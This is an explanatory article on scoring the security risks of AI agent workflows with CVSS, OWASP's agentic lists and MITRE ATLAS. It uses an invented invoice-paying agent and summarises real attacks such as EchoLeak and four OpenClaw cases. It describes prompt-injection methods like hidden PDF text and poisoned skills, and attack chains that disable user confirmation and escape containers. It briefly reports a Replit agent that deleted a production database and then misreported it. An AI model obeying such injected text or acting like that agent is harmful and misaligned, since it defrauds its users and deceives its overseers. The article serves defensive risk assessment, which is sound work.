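# Scoring the risks of AI agent workflows with OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and other taxonomies

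## What it means to score a workflow node by node

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it, for instance by searching a database or sending a message. Companies now give agents whole sequences of office tasks, and somebody has to judge which step could do the most damage if it failed or if an attacker gained control of it. One way to do this is risk scoring, in which an assessor breaks the process into steps, looks up what tends to go wrong at each kind of step, and gives each danger a number or a grade. Two of the main lists of dangers come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit, and MITRE, a US research organisation whose ATLAS knowledge base catalogues attacks on AI systems. Risk scoring comes from ordinary software security, where assessors usually score a fixed program with a known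 flaw.

### Agents, nodes and edges

OWASP acknowledges in version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that there is no settled definition of an agent. It defines one by function, as a system that sets and pursues goals autonomously, plans from its understanding of its surroundings, and acts through external tools with the help of memory. An agent acts through a tool by making a tool call. The model writes a structured request, such as one for a single row of a database, and conventional software executes it and returns the result to the model.

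In an agentic workflow, a language model plans, calls tools and passes results between steps or to other agents. Each step that an assessor can examine by itself is a node on the workflow diagram, such as a model call, a tool call, a memory read or a human approval. An edge carries the output of one node to another as input. A trust boundary marks where the level of privilege changes, such as between a public inbox and a payment system. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws eight trust boundaries through a model of a healthcare assistant. It treats every data flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure.

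That assumption saves a lot of work, but it is less reliable for agents than for other software. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in the agent's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent directly, because a web page, a document or a tool description can carry the text. OWASP describes instructions in tool descriptions that the model reads in full but human users cannot see. Once such text has crossed a boundary, it can move further within it.

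### An invoice agent

An invented example makes these terms concrete. The accounts department of a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, in five nodes.

| Node | Input | Permissions | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the email and its attachment | Any message to the invoices address, usually with a PDF; anyone can write to it | Read the mailbox, without sending or deleting | Full: nothing outside the agent changes |
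| 2. Extract the fields | The whole text of the email and the PDF | None beyond the model call, which returns supplier name, invoice number, amount, bank account and due date | Full: the node can run again |
| 3. Look up the supplier | The supplier name from node 2 | Search the company's supplier register, read-only, including the bank details on file | Full for the register, though the model keeps what it has read |
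| 4. Draft the payment | The extracted fields and the register entry | Create and edit drafts in the payment system | Full until submission: staff can delete the draft |
| 5. Submit the payment | The draft | Send money from the company's account through the bank's interface | Poor: once the money has left, recovery depends on the receiving bank and the payee |

One language model extracts the fields, writes the search query, writes the draft and calls the bank. No person approves the payment. If the register returns two suppliers with similar names, or the account number on file differs from the one on the invoice, the model also decides whether to search again, stop or continue.

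The email stays in the model's context (the text the model reads at each step) for the whole run, so a sentence in the attachment can influence the model at node 5 as directly as at node 2. The workflow therefore has more edges than a diagram of five boxes in a row would show. Trust boundaries lie between the outside world and node 1, between the agent and the supplier register, and between the company and the bank.

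A forged invoice with a false account number feeds the agent false data and would fool a careless clerk in the same way, so it is not prompt injection. White text on a white background in a PDF is prompt injection if it tells the agent to disregard the register and pay the account on the invoice. Comparing account numbers against the register catches the forgery, but it may miss the injection if the model does the comparing, because the model may follow the hidden instruction.

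### Threats, flaws and risk

Scoring has to distinguish "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the usual definitions. Its *Cyber Threat* entry defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, and its *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. For the invoice agent, a fraudster sending doctored PDFs is a threat, and the model's tendency to obey text in an attachment is a vulnerability.

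A vulnerability's severity reflects how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much harm would follow. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to exploit it. NIST's *risk* entry describes risk as typically a function of an event's adverse impact and the likelihood that it occurs, so a severe flaw on a machine nobody can reach may carry less risk than a modest one that criminals exploit daily. NIST's *likelihood of occurrence* entry defines likelihood as "a weighted factor based on a subjective analysis" of whether a threat can exploit a vulnerability.

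Likelihood also covers two separate estimates. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) distinguishes the chance that somebody attempts an attack from the chance that an attempted attack does harm. FAIR Institute's *What Is Vulnerability?*, a commentary from a body that promotes a rival, quantitative method, points out that the guide lets an organisation combine the two by taking the higher, the lower, only one of them, or a weighted average. The commentary calls this astonishing, with good reason. If outsiders will almost certainly try an attack that very rarely works, its likelihood is very high when the organisation takes the higher value and very low when it takes the lower. Two assessors who follow the guide and agree on every fact can therefore put the same attack at opposite ends of the list.

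A taxonomy, a threat model and a scoring system do different jobs, although one document may contain all three. A taxonomy is an organised list of threats, attack techniques or failures. A threat model identifies where those threats apply in a particular system, and a scoring system ranks the results. Nagaraja and Bahsi complain that research on language-model systems tends to stop at listing threats, which are left too abstract for anyone to estimate their likelihood or the harm they would do. An analyst can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is that an agent that can send money will read hidden text in a supplier's PDF, but not how likely "prompt injection" is in general.

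### CVSS 4.0, the standard severity score

Most attempts to score agents start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) or react against it. The non-profit FIRST, which supports computer security response teams, owns the standard, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) is the current specification. An analyst describes a flaw by answering eleven questions with fixed sets of answers. Five of them concern exploitability:

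- attack vector: whether the attacker can work over the internet, or needs a neighbouring network, local access or physical contact;
- attack complexity: whether the attacker must get round built-in defences;
- attack requirements: whether success depends on conditions in the deployment, such as winning a race between two processes;
- privileges required: what access the attacker must already have;
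- user interaction: whether another person must take part, knowingly or not.

The other six concern impact. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, both for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and for subsequent systems, which are any others affected. If an attacker uses a flaw in a mail server to corrupt a separate payroll database, the damage to the database counts as subsequent impact.

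The answers determine a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 0.1–3.9 are Low, 4.0–6.9 Medium, 7.0–8.9 High and 9.0–10.0 Critical. The scores are based on expert judgement about the order of severity. FIRST's working group sorted some 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets of comparable severity and used experts' comparisons of the sets to rank them from mildest to worst. Experts then chose where in the ranking each band should begin, to stay compatible with version 3, and the group fitted the sets in each band into that band's range of scores. Small adjustments separate the combinations within a set.

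A scale of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it gives ranks but not the distances between them, like finishing places in a race. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 5 to 6 may differ in size from the step from 8 to 9. Adding or averaging such scores assumes equal steps, which the scale does not guarantee.

The eleven answers produce only the base score, which describes the flaw in general and assumes a reasonable worst case. Organisations that run the software can refine it. A threat metric lowers the score when nobody has reported attacks or published working attack code, and environmental metrics let the organisation override the base answers to suit its own set-up. Many organisations never fill these in, so the metrics default to the worst case. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against assessing risk from the base score alone. The US government's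 National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes scores for known software flaws, supplies only base metrics, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". If a vendor announces a flaw without giving any details, NVD scores it 10.0, which is a sensible precaution but means the score reflects the missing information as much as the flaw.

### Why the score fits agents poorly

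OWASP uses the example of SQL injection, an attack in which a program runs a visitor's input as a database command. In ordinary software, the application's permissions set a fixed limit on the damage. OWASP imagines such a flaw, scored 8.0, in a passive reporting tool, and then in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor. OWASP rates the risk High in the first case and Critical in the second, although the code is the same. AIVSS therefore raises the CVSS score to account for agent properties such as autonomy and memory.

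The example only partly supports OWASP's argument, because CVSS 4.0 already has a place for damage beyond the vulnerable system. OWASP tells assessors to rate subsequent impact by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools and its contacts with other agents, so an assessor who knows the agent's reach can include it in the score. The agent's choices are harder to score. FIRST instructs analysts to limit impact to a final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. A reporting tool's permissions largely determine that outcome, but the invoice agent's outcome depends on what the model does after reading the hostile text. The same PDF might lead to a fraudulent payment in one run and a refusal in another.

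CVSS handles that sort of variation poorly. Its lower level of attack complexity presumes that the attacker can expect repeatable success, and its higher level is for attacks that must defeat a defence. An attack that works only some of the time fits best under attack requirements, but that metric has only two values, none and present, so a hidden instruction that succeeds once in fifty attempts would be rated "present", as would one that succeeds every other time. CVSS also handles reversibility poorly. Its optional recovery metric describes how a service recovers after an attack, and the standard doesn't let it change the score.

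Researchers who have applied CVSS to language-model systems report similar trouble. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026)

One risk assessment used CVSS 3.1, which has no metrics designed for agents calling tools in a loop or for floods of prompts that run up the victim's bill. Approximating these with the available metrics gave quite different attacks similar exploitability values, which made the ranking less clear. According to the paper, CVSS 4.0 is better suited to such systems.

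*SkillVetBench* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads to learn a task. Skills that exposed data averaged 1.84 on CVSS 4.0 and skills with supply-chain problems averaged 2.30, both in the Low band, yet a language model used as a judge rated them suspicious. The paper attributes this disagreement to harm that arises when the agent follows the instructions or fetches further components at run time, which a static score cannot measure. That is plausible, but the disagreement does not by itself show which method is right.

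### From diagram to score in five steps

Scoring methods use different lists and arithmetic but follow much the same general procedure. Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare study is a convenient example.

1. Draw the graph. The assessor sets down the nodes, edges and trust boundaries, with the inputs and permissions of each node. Nagaraja and Bahsi worked with five components: a web application, a platform holding patient records, an orchestrating agent, outside resources and the language model.

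2. Attach taxonomy entries to nodes and edges. The healthcare study drew on MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's list for language models and STRIDE, an older checklist of six kinds of threat such as spoofing and tampering. In the invoice workflow, prompt injection belongs on the edge that carries the attachment to the model, and misuse of a payment tool belongs on node 5.

3. Choose the axes, the dimensions on which to rate each danger. Likelihood and impact are the usual pair, and autonomy or reversibility can join them. Nagaraja and Bahsi judged likelihood by how much knowledge of the organisation's procedures an attack demands and how technically difficult it is. Their impact scale runs from no clinical harm to life-threatening harm or system-wide failure. An accounts department would have to write its own, probably in money.

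4. Score each entry where it is attached. This goes better if the assessor first writes the threat out as a small story, with a precondition, an execution phase and a final impact. For the invoice agent the precondition is that the model reads strangers' attachments without any filter, the execution is the arrival of a PDF with hidden instructions, and the impact is a payment to the wrong account. Writing it out can also expose a shared cause. In the healthcare study, unfiltered outside content opened the way both to indirect prompt injection and to poisoning of the knowledge base.

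5. Combine the scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Where several routes led to the same harm, they traced them in an attack tree, a diagram that branches from the attacker's goal down to the individual steps, and took the likelihood of the most feasible route.

The fifth step depends most on treating ordinal scores as quantities. Multiplication gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score, although few managers would treat them alike. OWASP tells users of AIVSS not to average scores across findings, and to read each by its severity band. Averaging the scores of the invoice agent's five nodes would dilute the score of the step that sends the money with those of four steps that staff can undo.

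## The OWASP lists of risks to AI agents

An assessor who has diagrammed a workflow needs a list of risks to attach to it. OWASP publishes four such lists, which overlap considerably. The oldest, the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications, covers any software built on an LLM. OWASP's working group on agents, the Agentic Security Initiative (ASI), produced two more, a long catalogue called *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* and a short Top 10 for Agentic Applications, usually called the ASI Top 10. The fourth is the set of ten "core risks" at the start of the AIVSS document.

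| List | Date | Unit | How OWASP chose the entries | Ranked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | Current edition August 2026 | A mixture of attacks, causes and consequences | Expert vote, compared with incident data | Yes |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | From February 2025; version 1.1 December 2025 | Threats, 17 in the later form | Threat modelling by the working group | No; T1, T2 and so on are labels |
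| ASI Top 10 | December 2025 | A mixture of attack techniques and failures | Expert judgement, incidents and consultation | Numbered, with no stated ranking rule |
| AIVSS core risks | Version 0.8, no earlier than December 2025 | Classes of vulnerability | Cross-industry analysis and threat modelling | Yes, by experts' view of severity |

### How OWASP drew up the lists

The latest OWASP list for LLM applications is dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, weaknesses in the supply chain, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in vectors and embeddings, and poor handling of the model's output. Excessive agency means that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom than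 its task needs. It has risen to third from sixth in the 2025 edition (reproduced in *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos, 2026).

The first three entries are different kinds of things. Prompt injection is an attack, disclosure is a consequence, and excessive agency is a cause. One incident can easily involve all three, so adding up their scores may count it more than once.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, reports that OWASP analysed 7,714 incidents for the 2026 list, the first time it had used such data, although the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote. The post quotes OWASP as saying that the vote and the data "parted ways in specific, useful places", and its headline claims that the top risk almost missed the list. A risk's rank therefore reflects opinion as well as frequency, and an assessor can't read it as a likelihood.

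*Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* covers agents in more detail. OWASP (2025) describes it as a reference based on threat models, and its 17 entries suit an assessor who wants to trace particular attacks through a design. The same announcement introduced the ASI Top 10 on December 10, 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. A review board with members from NIST, the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations evaluated the Top 10. OWASP gives no rule in the announcement for the order of the entries, so ASI02's lower number is not evidence that it is worse than ASI08.

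OWASP says the core risks in its AIVSS document are listed from most to least severe, beginning with tool misuse. But when the AIVSS project surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they ranked access control violation first and goal manipulation, which is last in the document, close behind. Assessors should therefore not treat the document's order as a ranking.

### The ten agentic entries

Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a walkthrough by a member of the review board, quotes or paraphrases OWASP's definition of each entry. The examples here are from Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the Top 10.

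- ASI01, agent goal hijack: an attacker changes what the agent is working towards. In a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, an email contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments outside the organisation.
- ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation: the agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool harmfully. A crafted request leads an agent to treat valid records as "old items", delete them and email the affected data to an outsider.
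- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse: an attacker exploits trust or delegation to gain access that the agent should not have. A coding assistant's powerful access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code, leaks to a lesser agent during a handover. An attacker then gets the lesser agent to make a private repository public.
- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a component from a third party is malicious, or somebody has tampered with it. An attacker plants text in the metadata of a GitHub tool so that its output suggests further actions, and the agent performs them with its own credentials.
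- ASI05, unexpected code execution: an attacker gets the agent to run harmful code. Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, read a web page that told it to download and run a script. The script escaped from the agent's isolated environment and ran on the host computer.
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning: an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and uses again. Text inserted into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant distorted its answers weeks later.
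- ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication: agents exchange messages without adequate checks on the sender or the content. An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it privileged instructions, which the attacker can read or change.
- ASI08, cascading failures: one fault spreads through several agents and does more damage as it goes. A security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and the agents downstream shut systems down and isolate networks.
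- ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation: a person relies on an agent's output and takes a harmful decision. Copilot declares a supplier payment safe because of a poisoned memory entry, and a finance clerk approves the fraud.
- ASI10, rogue agents: a compromised or misaligned agent departs from its intended function. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion.

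The evidence for these entries is uneven. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) calls them the "lived experience" of early adopters. The post names an incident or a demonstrated exploit for six entries, but none for privilege abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or human trust. An assessor therefore has less evidence for estimating the likelihood of a cascading failure than of goal hijack, though the lack of examples doesn't make those four risks unlikely.

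### Nodes, edges and the whole graph

An assessor can tell fairly well from the definitions where each entry belongs on a workflow diagram. Tool misuse belongs on a single node, the tool call, because the assessor can examine what one tool could do with bad instructions. Unexpected code execution belongs on any node that runs code, and human trust exploitation belongs on any node where a person approves something.

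Insecure inter-agent communication is a risk in the connection between two agents, which is an edge in the workflow graph. An attacker can forge messages between agents that both work correctly, so inspecting each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

Cascading failures are a property of the whole graph. In the false alarm example, the first agent makes one mistake and the others follow their normal procedures. The harm depends on how many agents accept the alarm and what each can switch off, so it can't be assessed from any single node or edge. Rogue agents (ASI10) are similar, at least according to OWASP's AIVSS document, which treats ASI10 as a condition that emerges when access control, traceability and goal enforcement all fail, and does not give it its own vulnerability class.

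The remaining entries involve more than one of these positions. A goal hijack arrives through an edge that carries untrusted text and takes effect at the model call that reads it. Privilege abuse depends on a node's permissions and on whether credentials are passed to the next node. A supply chain flaw is in a component that a node loads, but it may be visible only in the component's output. Memory poisoning involves data that the agent stores in one run and retrieves in another, so a diagram of a single run may not show it at all.

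In the invoice workflow, goal hijack applies to the same edge as prompt injection, and tool misuse applies to node 5. Insecure inter-agent communication does not apply because there is only one agent, and human trust exploitation (ASI09) does not apply because nobody approves the payment. Adding a clerk to check each draft would probably make the workflow safer, but ASI09 would then apply, so the number of entries that apply is a poor measure of risk.

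Sotiropoulos's slides shorten the list for each type of deployment. For a single agent built in-house, such as the invoice agent, they include seven entries and leave out supply chain vulnerabilities, inter-agent communication and cascading failures. For an internal system of several agents, they focus on inter-agent communication, cascading failures, memory poisoning, privilege abuse and rogue agents. This second selection omits goal hijack, although a hostile email could reach a group of agents as easily as a single one. The selections are more useful as a guide to the risks each type of deployment adds than as a checklist.

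### One email, three entries

Suppose the company tightens the invoice workflow. The agent may now pay only accounts in the supplier register, and only the treasurer may add an account. But the treasurer used the agent yesterday, and its memory still holds a token that proves her identity. An email arrives with a hidden instruction to add the attacker's account to the register and pay the invoice into it.

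If the agent obeys, the attack fits three entries. The attacker has redirected the agent's goal (ASI01). The agent uses the treasurer's token to add the account (ASI03), then sends the money with its own payment tool and ordinary permissions (ASI02).

OWASP's definitions separate ASI02 from ASI03 for any single action, since tool misuse stays within the agent's authority and privilege abuse goes beyond it. But an attack is usually a chain of actions, and this one includes both kinds. In the original workflow, the agent could pay any account, so the same email would have fitted only ASI01 and ASI02. The attack on the better-protected version also fits ASI03 because the attacker needs an extra step.

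Because the email attack fits three headings, summing its scores produces a wrong ranking. The healthcare study multiplies likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose an assessor using this method gives the email attack a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, for a score of 10. Suppose also that the agent sometimes pays an invoice twice when the bank's interface is slow. That fits only ASI02, and with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 it scores 12. If the assessor scores each scenario once, the double payment ranks first. If the assessor enters the email attack under all three headings and adds the scores, the attack ranks first, by 30 to 12, even though neither risk has changed.

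The three entries describe stages of one event with one loss, so adding their scores wrongly treats them as separate events, each with its own loss. The attack also fails if any stage fails, so it can't be more likely than its least likely stage. Adding the scores overstates the benefit of a fix as well. A filter that strips hidden text from emails would take 30 points off the total, as if it had removed three risks.

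Moving between lists makes the problem worse. The AIVSS document contains a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one list to those of another. It assigns each ASI entry one primary and two secondary core risks. The single email falls under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03, which the crosswalk matches to eight of the ten core risks, including one about exploiting several agents, although the company has only one agent. Access control violation appears under five ASI entries in the crosswalk and supply chain risk under one, so anyone who summed scores across it would unintentionally give access control up to five times the weight of the supply chain.

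OWASP says it deliberately repeated material across the core risks because real incidents share causes. The overlap helps an assessor choose fixes. Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP's recommendations include treating all natural-language input as untrusted (ASI01), requiring approval for individual actions (ASI02), and limiting permissions by task and time (ASI03). Each would interrupt the email attack at a different point. It makes sense to score the attack path once and label it with all three entries.

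### How coverage depends on the list

Developers of security products often report how much of an OWASP list their products cover, and coverage varies widely from list to list. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, presents a filter that checks the text going into and out of an agent. The team sorted 185 risk variants into a taxonomy and compared it with three OWASP lists.

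| OWASP list | Entries covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| ASI Top 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The taxonomy is the same in all three rows, but a buyer would conclude that it is nearly complete from the first row alone, or that it misses half the problem from the second alone. The comparison also uses an LLM list that predates the 2026 edition.

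The paper attributes the gaps to the filter's design. The filter examines one message at a time, without the conversation history, so it excludes threats that arise between agents, such as cascading failures and poisoned communication. It also excludes architecture and governance issues, such as supply chain integrity and audit logs, and model weaknesses, such as misinformation from hallucination. These limits are sensible for a fast filter, but the agentic lists devote more of their entries to such threats, which would account for the lower shares.

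The percentages also give every entry equal weight, and a covered entry may still leave gaps at particular nodes. *SingGuard-NSFA* relies mainly on checking the user's request and leaves attacks that arrive through tool results or retrieved documents to a second check on the agent's response. The invoice agent's most dangerous input is an attachment from a stranger, so the team might have to depend on that second check, which is its weaker defence.

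A governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance, has a page titled *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Like *SingGuard-NSFA*, the page lists six of the ten ASI entries, but not the same six. It includes supply chain vulnerabilities and inter-agent communication, which *SingGuard-NSFA* treats as out of scope. It omits tool misuse, privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents, and gives no reason. An accounts department that built its checklist from this page would miss two of the three entries in the email attack.

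### Whether the lists confirm one another

Agreement among several lists is good evidence that they name the right dangers only if their compilers worked independently, and most did not. *SingGuard-NSFA*, for example, builds its taxonomy from a survey of three OWASP documents and then validates it against the same three. This comparison can show what the taxonomy leaves out, but not whether OWASP's categories are right.

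In the AIVSS document, OWASP describes the AIVSS core risks as the categories "on which the Top 10 is largely based". If that is correct, agreement between the core risks and the ASI Top 10 is not independent confirmation of either list.

The leaders of the Top 10 describe its origins differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the entries to respond to incidents, and mention AIVSS only as one of several efforts the Top 10 maps to. Sotiropoulos's slides also describe the list as built on the initiative's existing work. NHI Management Group, which offers a training course on non-human identities, traces the Top 10 to *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* and says it merely aligns with AIVSS.

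The entries are consistent with either account. Eight of the ten core risks are the primary match for at least one ASI entry. The other two, untraceability and insecure interaction with critical systems, have no ASI entry of their own. Three ASI entries also lack a core risk of their own, so the AIVSS document places unexpected code execution under tool misuse, human trust exploitation under identity impersonation, and rogue agents under access control violation. If the Top 10 began as a version of the core risks, its editors changed it considerably.

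The two lists are not independent on either account. Michael Bargury, who co-leads AIVSS, sat on the review board for the Top 10, and the Top 10's leaders released version 1.1 of *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* to align it with the new list. OWASP has since added more links. According to OWASP (2026), the 2026 LLM list expands its mappings to the ASI Top 10, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's frameworks. OWASP also publishes a two-way crosswalk between the ASI Top 10 and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Crosswalks save assessors work by letting them translate findings from one vocabulary to another. They also make the lists more alike over time, so a danger that appears on all four may have entered through one group's judgement. The incident collection behind the 2026 LLM list is a better test than agreement between lists, because incidents can contradict the experts, and in some places they did.

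## MITRE ATLAS and its mapping of attacks on OpenClaw

OWASP's lists depend mainly on experts' judgement of what could go wrong with an agent. MITRE instead builds ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) from attacks already carried out as crimes, security tests or academic experiments. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, traces ATLAS to a project that MITRE and Microsoft began in 2020. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

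### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS has five types of entry:

- a tactic is something the attacker wants at a given stage, such as initial access to a system;
- a technique is a method of achieving a tactic;
- a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique;
- a mitigation is a measure that makes one or more techniques harder to use;
- a case study is an account of one attack, with the techniques the attacker used.

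Prompt injection, for instance, is a technique under the execution tactic. It has three sub-techniques. In direct injection, the attacker sends instructions to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in material the model reads. In triggered injection, the instructions take effect only after a later event.

MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics in its data file for July 2026. Fourteen come from ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, such as by training a copy to practise on. MITRE arranges the tactics in rough order from reconnaissance to impact, and one technique can belong to several. For example, changing an agent's configuration counts as both persistence (keeping access to a system) and defence evasion.

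Every technique needs published research or a documented incident behind it. Since September 2025 MITRE has also graded this evidence, in a field it calls maturity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting;
- Demonstrated: it has worked on a realistic system, in a demonstration or an exercise by a red team (security staff who play the attacker);
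- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The grade describes the best evidence for a technique, not how often attackers use it. For example, MITRE grades studying a target through its researchers' preprints as Demonstrated, but studying it through its technical blogs as only Feasible. An attacker who reads a company's preprints presumably reads its blog too, so the difference probably lies in what people have documented.

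### Agent techniques since September 2025

In ATLAS release 5.0.0 (September 2025), MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, mostly concerning agents, from its work with the security company Zenity. One is AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which the attacker plants content in an agent's long-term memory or in a single conversation. It largely overlaps with OWASP's ASI06. Another is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker extracts data through the agent's own tools, such as email. In several others, the attacker learns how an agent is set up or takes credentials from its configuration. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation.

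The catalogue has grown quickly since then. The table's first row comes from MITRE, the second from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the vendor Vectra AI, and the third from CyberDefenders, except for the number of mitigations, which comes from the training body EC-Council.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
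| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 140 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | about 170 | 35 | 57 |

The sixteenth tactic is Lateral Movement, in which the attacker moves from one system to another. MITRE notes in its description that agents make good targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

In early 2026 MITRE added mainly agent cases. Three date from January 30. In one, researchers got the coding assistant Cursor to try to send out credentials, using a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. In another, HiddenLayer, an AI security company, hid instructions in a PDF and got Anthropic's Claude to delete a user's files. In the third, somebody slipped malicious code into Amazon's coding assistant. MITRE added four cases about OpenClaw on February 6 and three more agent cases at the end of March.

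Much of this work came from Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). These totals cover a phase that ended with the April updates, so they overlap with the growth shown in the table. The project also added a maturity filter to the ATLAS website and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Sixteen organisations contributed, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and five banks.

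### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can run commands on the computer, and users can extend it with skills from a public registry, ClawHub. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on it, all from a ten-day period.

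1. Exposed control interfaces (January 25). A researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet, some with no login. He read credentials for other services from the configuration, then typed requests into the chat window. On at least one machine he gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which OpenClaw was running.
2. A poisoned skill (January 26). O'Reilly published a skill containing a hidden instruction. When users ran the skill, their agents executed a command that contacted his server. He used this only to warn them, but a criminal could have stolen their data.
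3. One-click takeover (February 1). The security company DepthFirst showed that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the victim's computer.
4. Remote control by prompt injection (February 3). HiddenLayer built a web page with hidden instructions. An OpenClaw agent that read it ran a script, which planted further instructions in the standing text that the model reads in later sessions. The attacker could then go on sending the agent commands.

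MITRE matched these attacks to ATLAS techniques and drew the paths as a single graph. Its technique table is arranged by tactic, from initial access to impact, and the names in it fit the one-click attack like this:

| Step | What happens | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The victim clicks a link, and a script steals an access token through the browser | User Execution: Malicious Link | Execution |
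| 2 | The attacker uses the token to turn off user confirmation | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Defence evasion |
| 3 | The attacker gets commands to run outside the container | Escape to Host | Privilege escalation |

The full case records are longer. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, on PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists 18 steps and 17 techniques for HiddenLayer's attack. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* lists ten steps and ten techniques for O'Reilly's first attack.

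MITRE reports that the investigation found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but it doesn't identify them. Several techniques in the table, including context poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. Assessors of other agents should therefore not dismiss the techniques as peculiar to OpenClaw.

### The chokepoint techniques

Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team "deduced chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". In the investigation itself, MITRE describes the techniques as "common" and "critical" and lists direct and indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation, and changes to an agent's configuration. It chose them because they recur across the attack graph.

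A chokepoint is usually a place that every route has to pass through, so a defender who closes it stops all the traffic. A technique can recur across attacks without being necessary to all of them. MITRE's summaries of the four cases allow a rough check of whether the recurring techniques are chokepoints.

| Attack | Prompt injection | Tool invocation | Configuration change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed interfaces | Yes, direct | Yes | Not mentioned; the attacker reads the configuration |
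| Poisoned skill | Yes, indirect | Yes | Not mentioned |
| One-click takeover | No | Commands run on the host | Yes |
| Remote control | Yes, indirect | Yes | Arguably, through the planted instructions |

A perfect defence against prompt injection would have stopped three of the attacks at some point, but not the one-click takeover, which didn't require manipulating the model. Tool invocation comes closest to a chokepoint, since every attack ends with the attacker running commands.

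Configuration changes appear less often in the summaries, but they may matter more than their frequency suggests. MITRE recommends human approval as a mitigation for several of the harmful actions in its table, but the one-click attacker stole an access token and turned approval off before running commands on the victim's computer. A company that relies on a person to confirm payments should therefore check whether the agent, or anyone who controls it, can change that setting. In February, MITRE had no mitigation for configuration changes and marked the entry "Still Under Investigation" in its table.

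### Using ATLAS on a workflow

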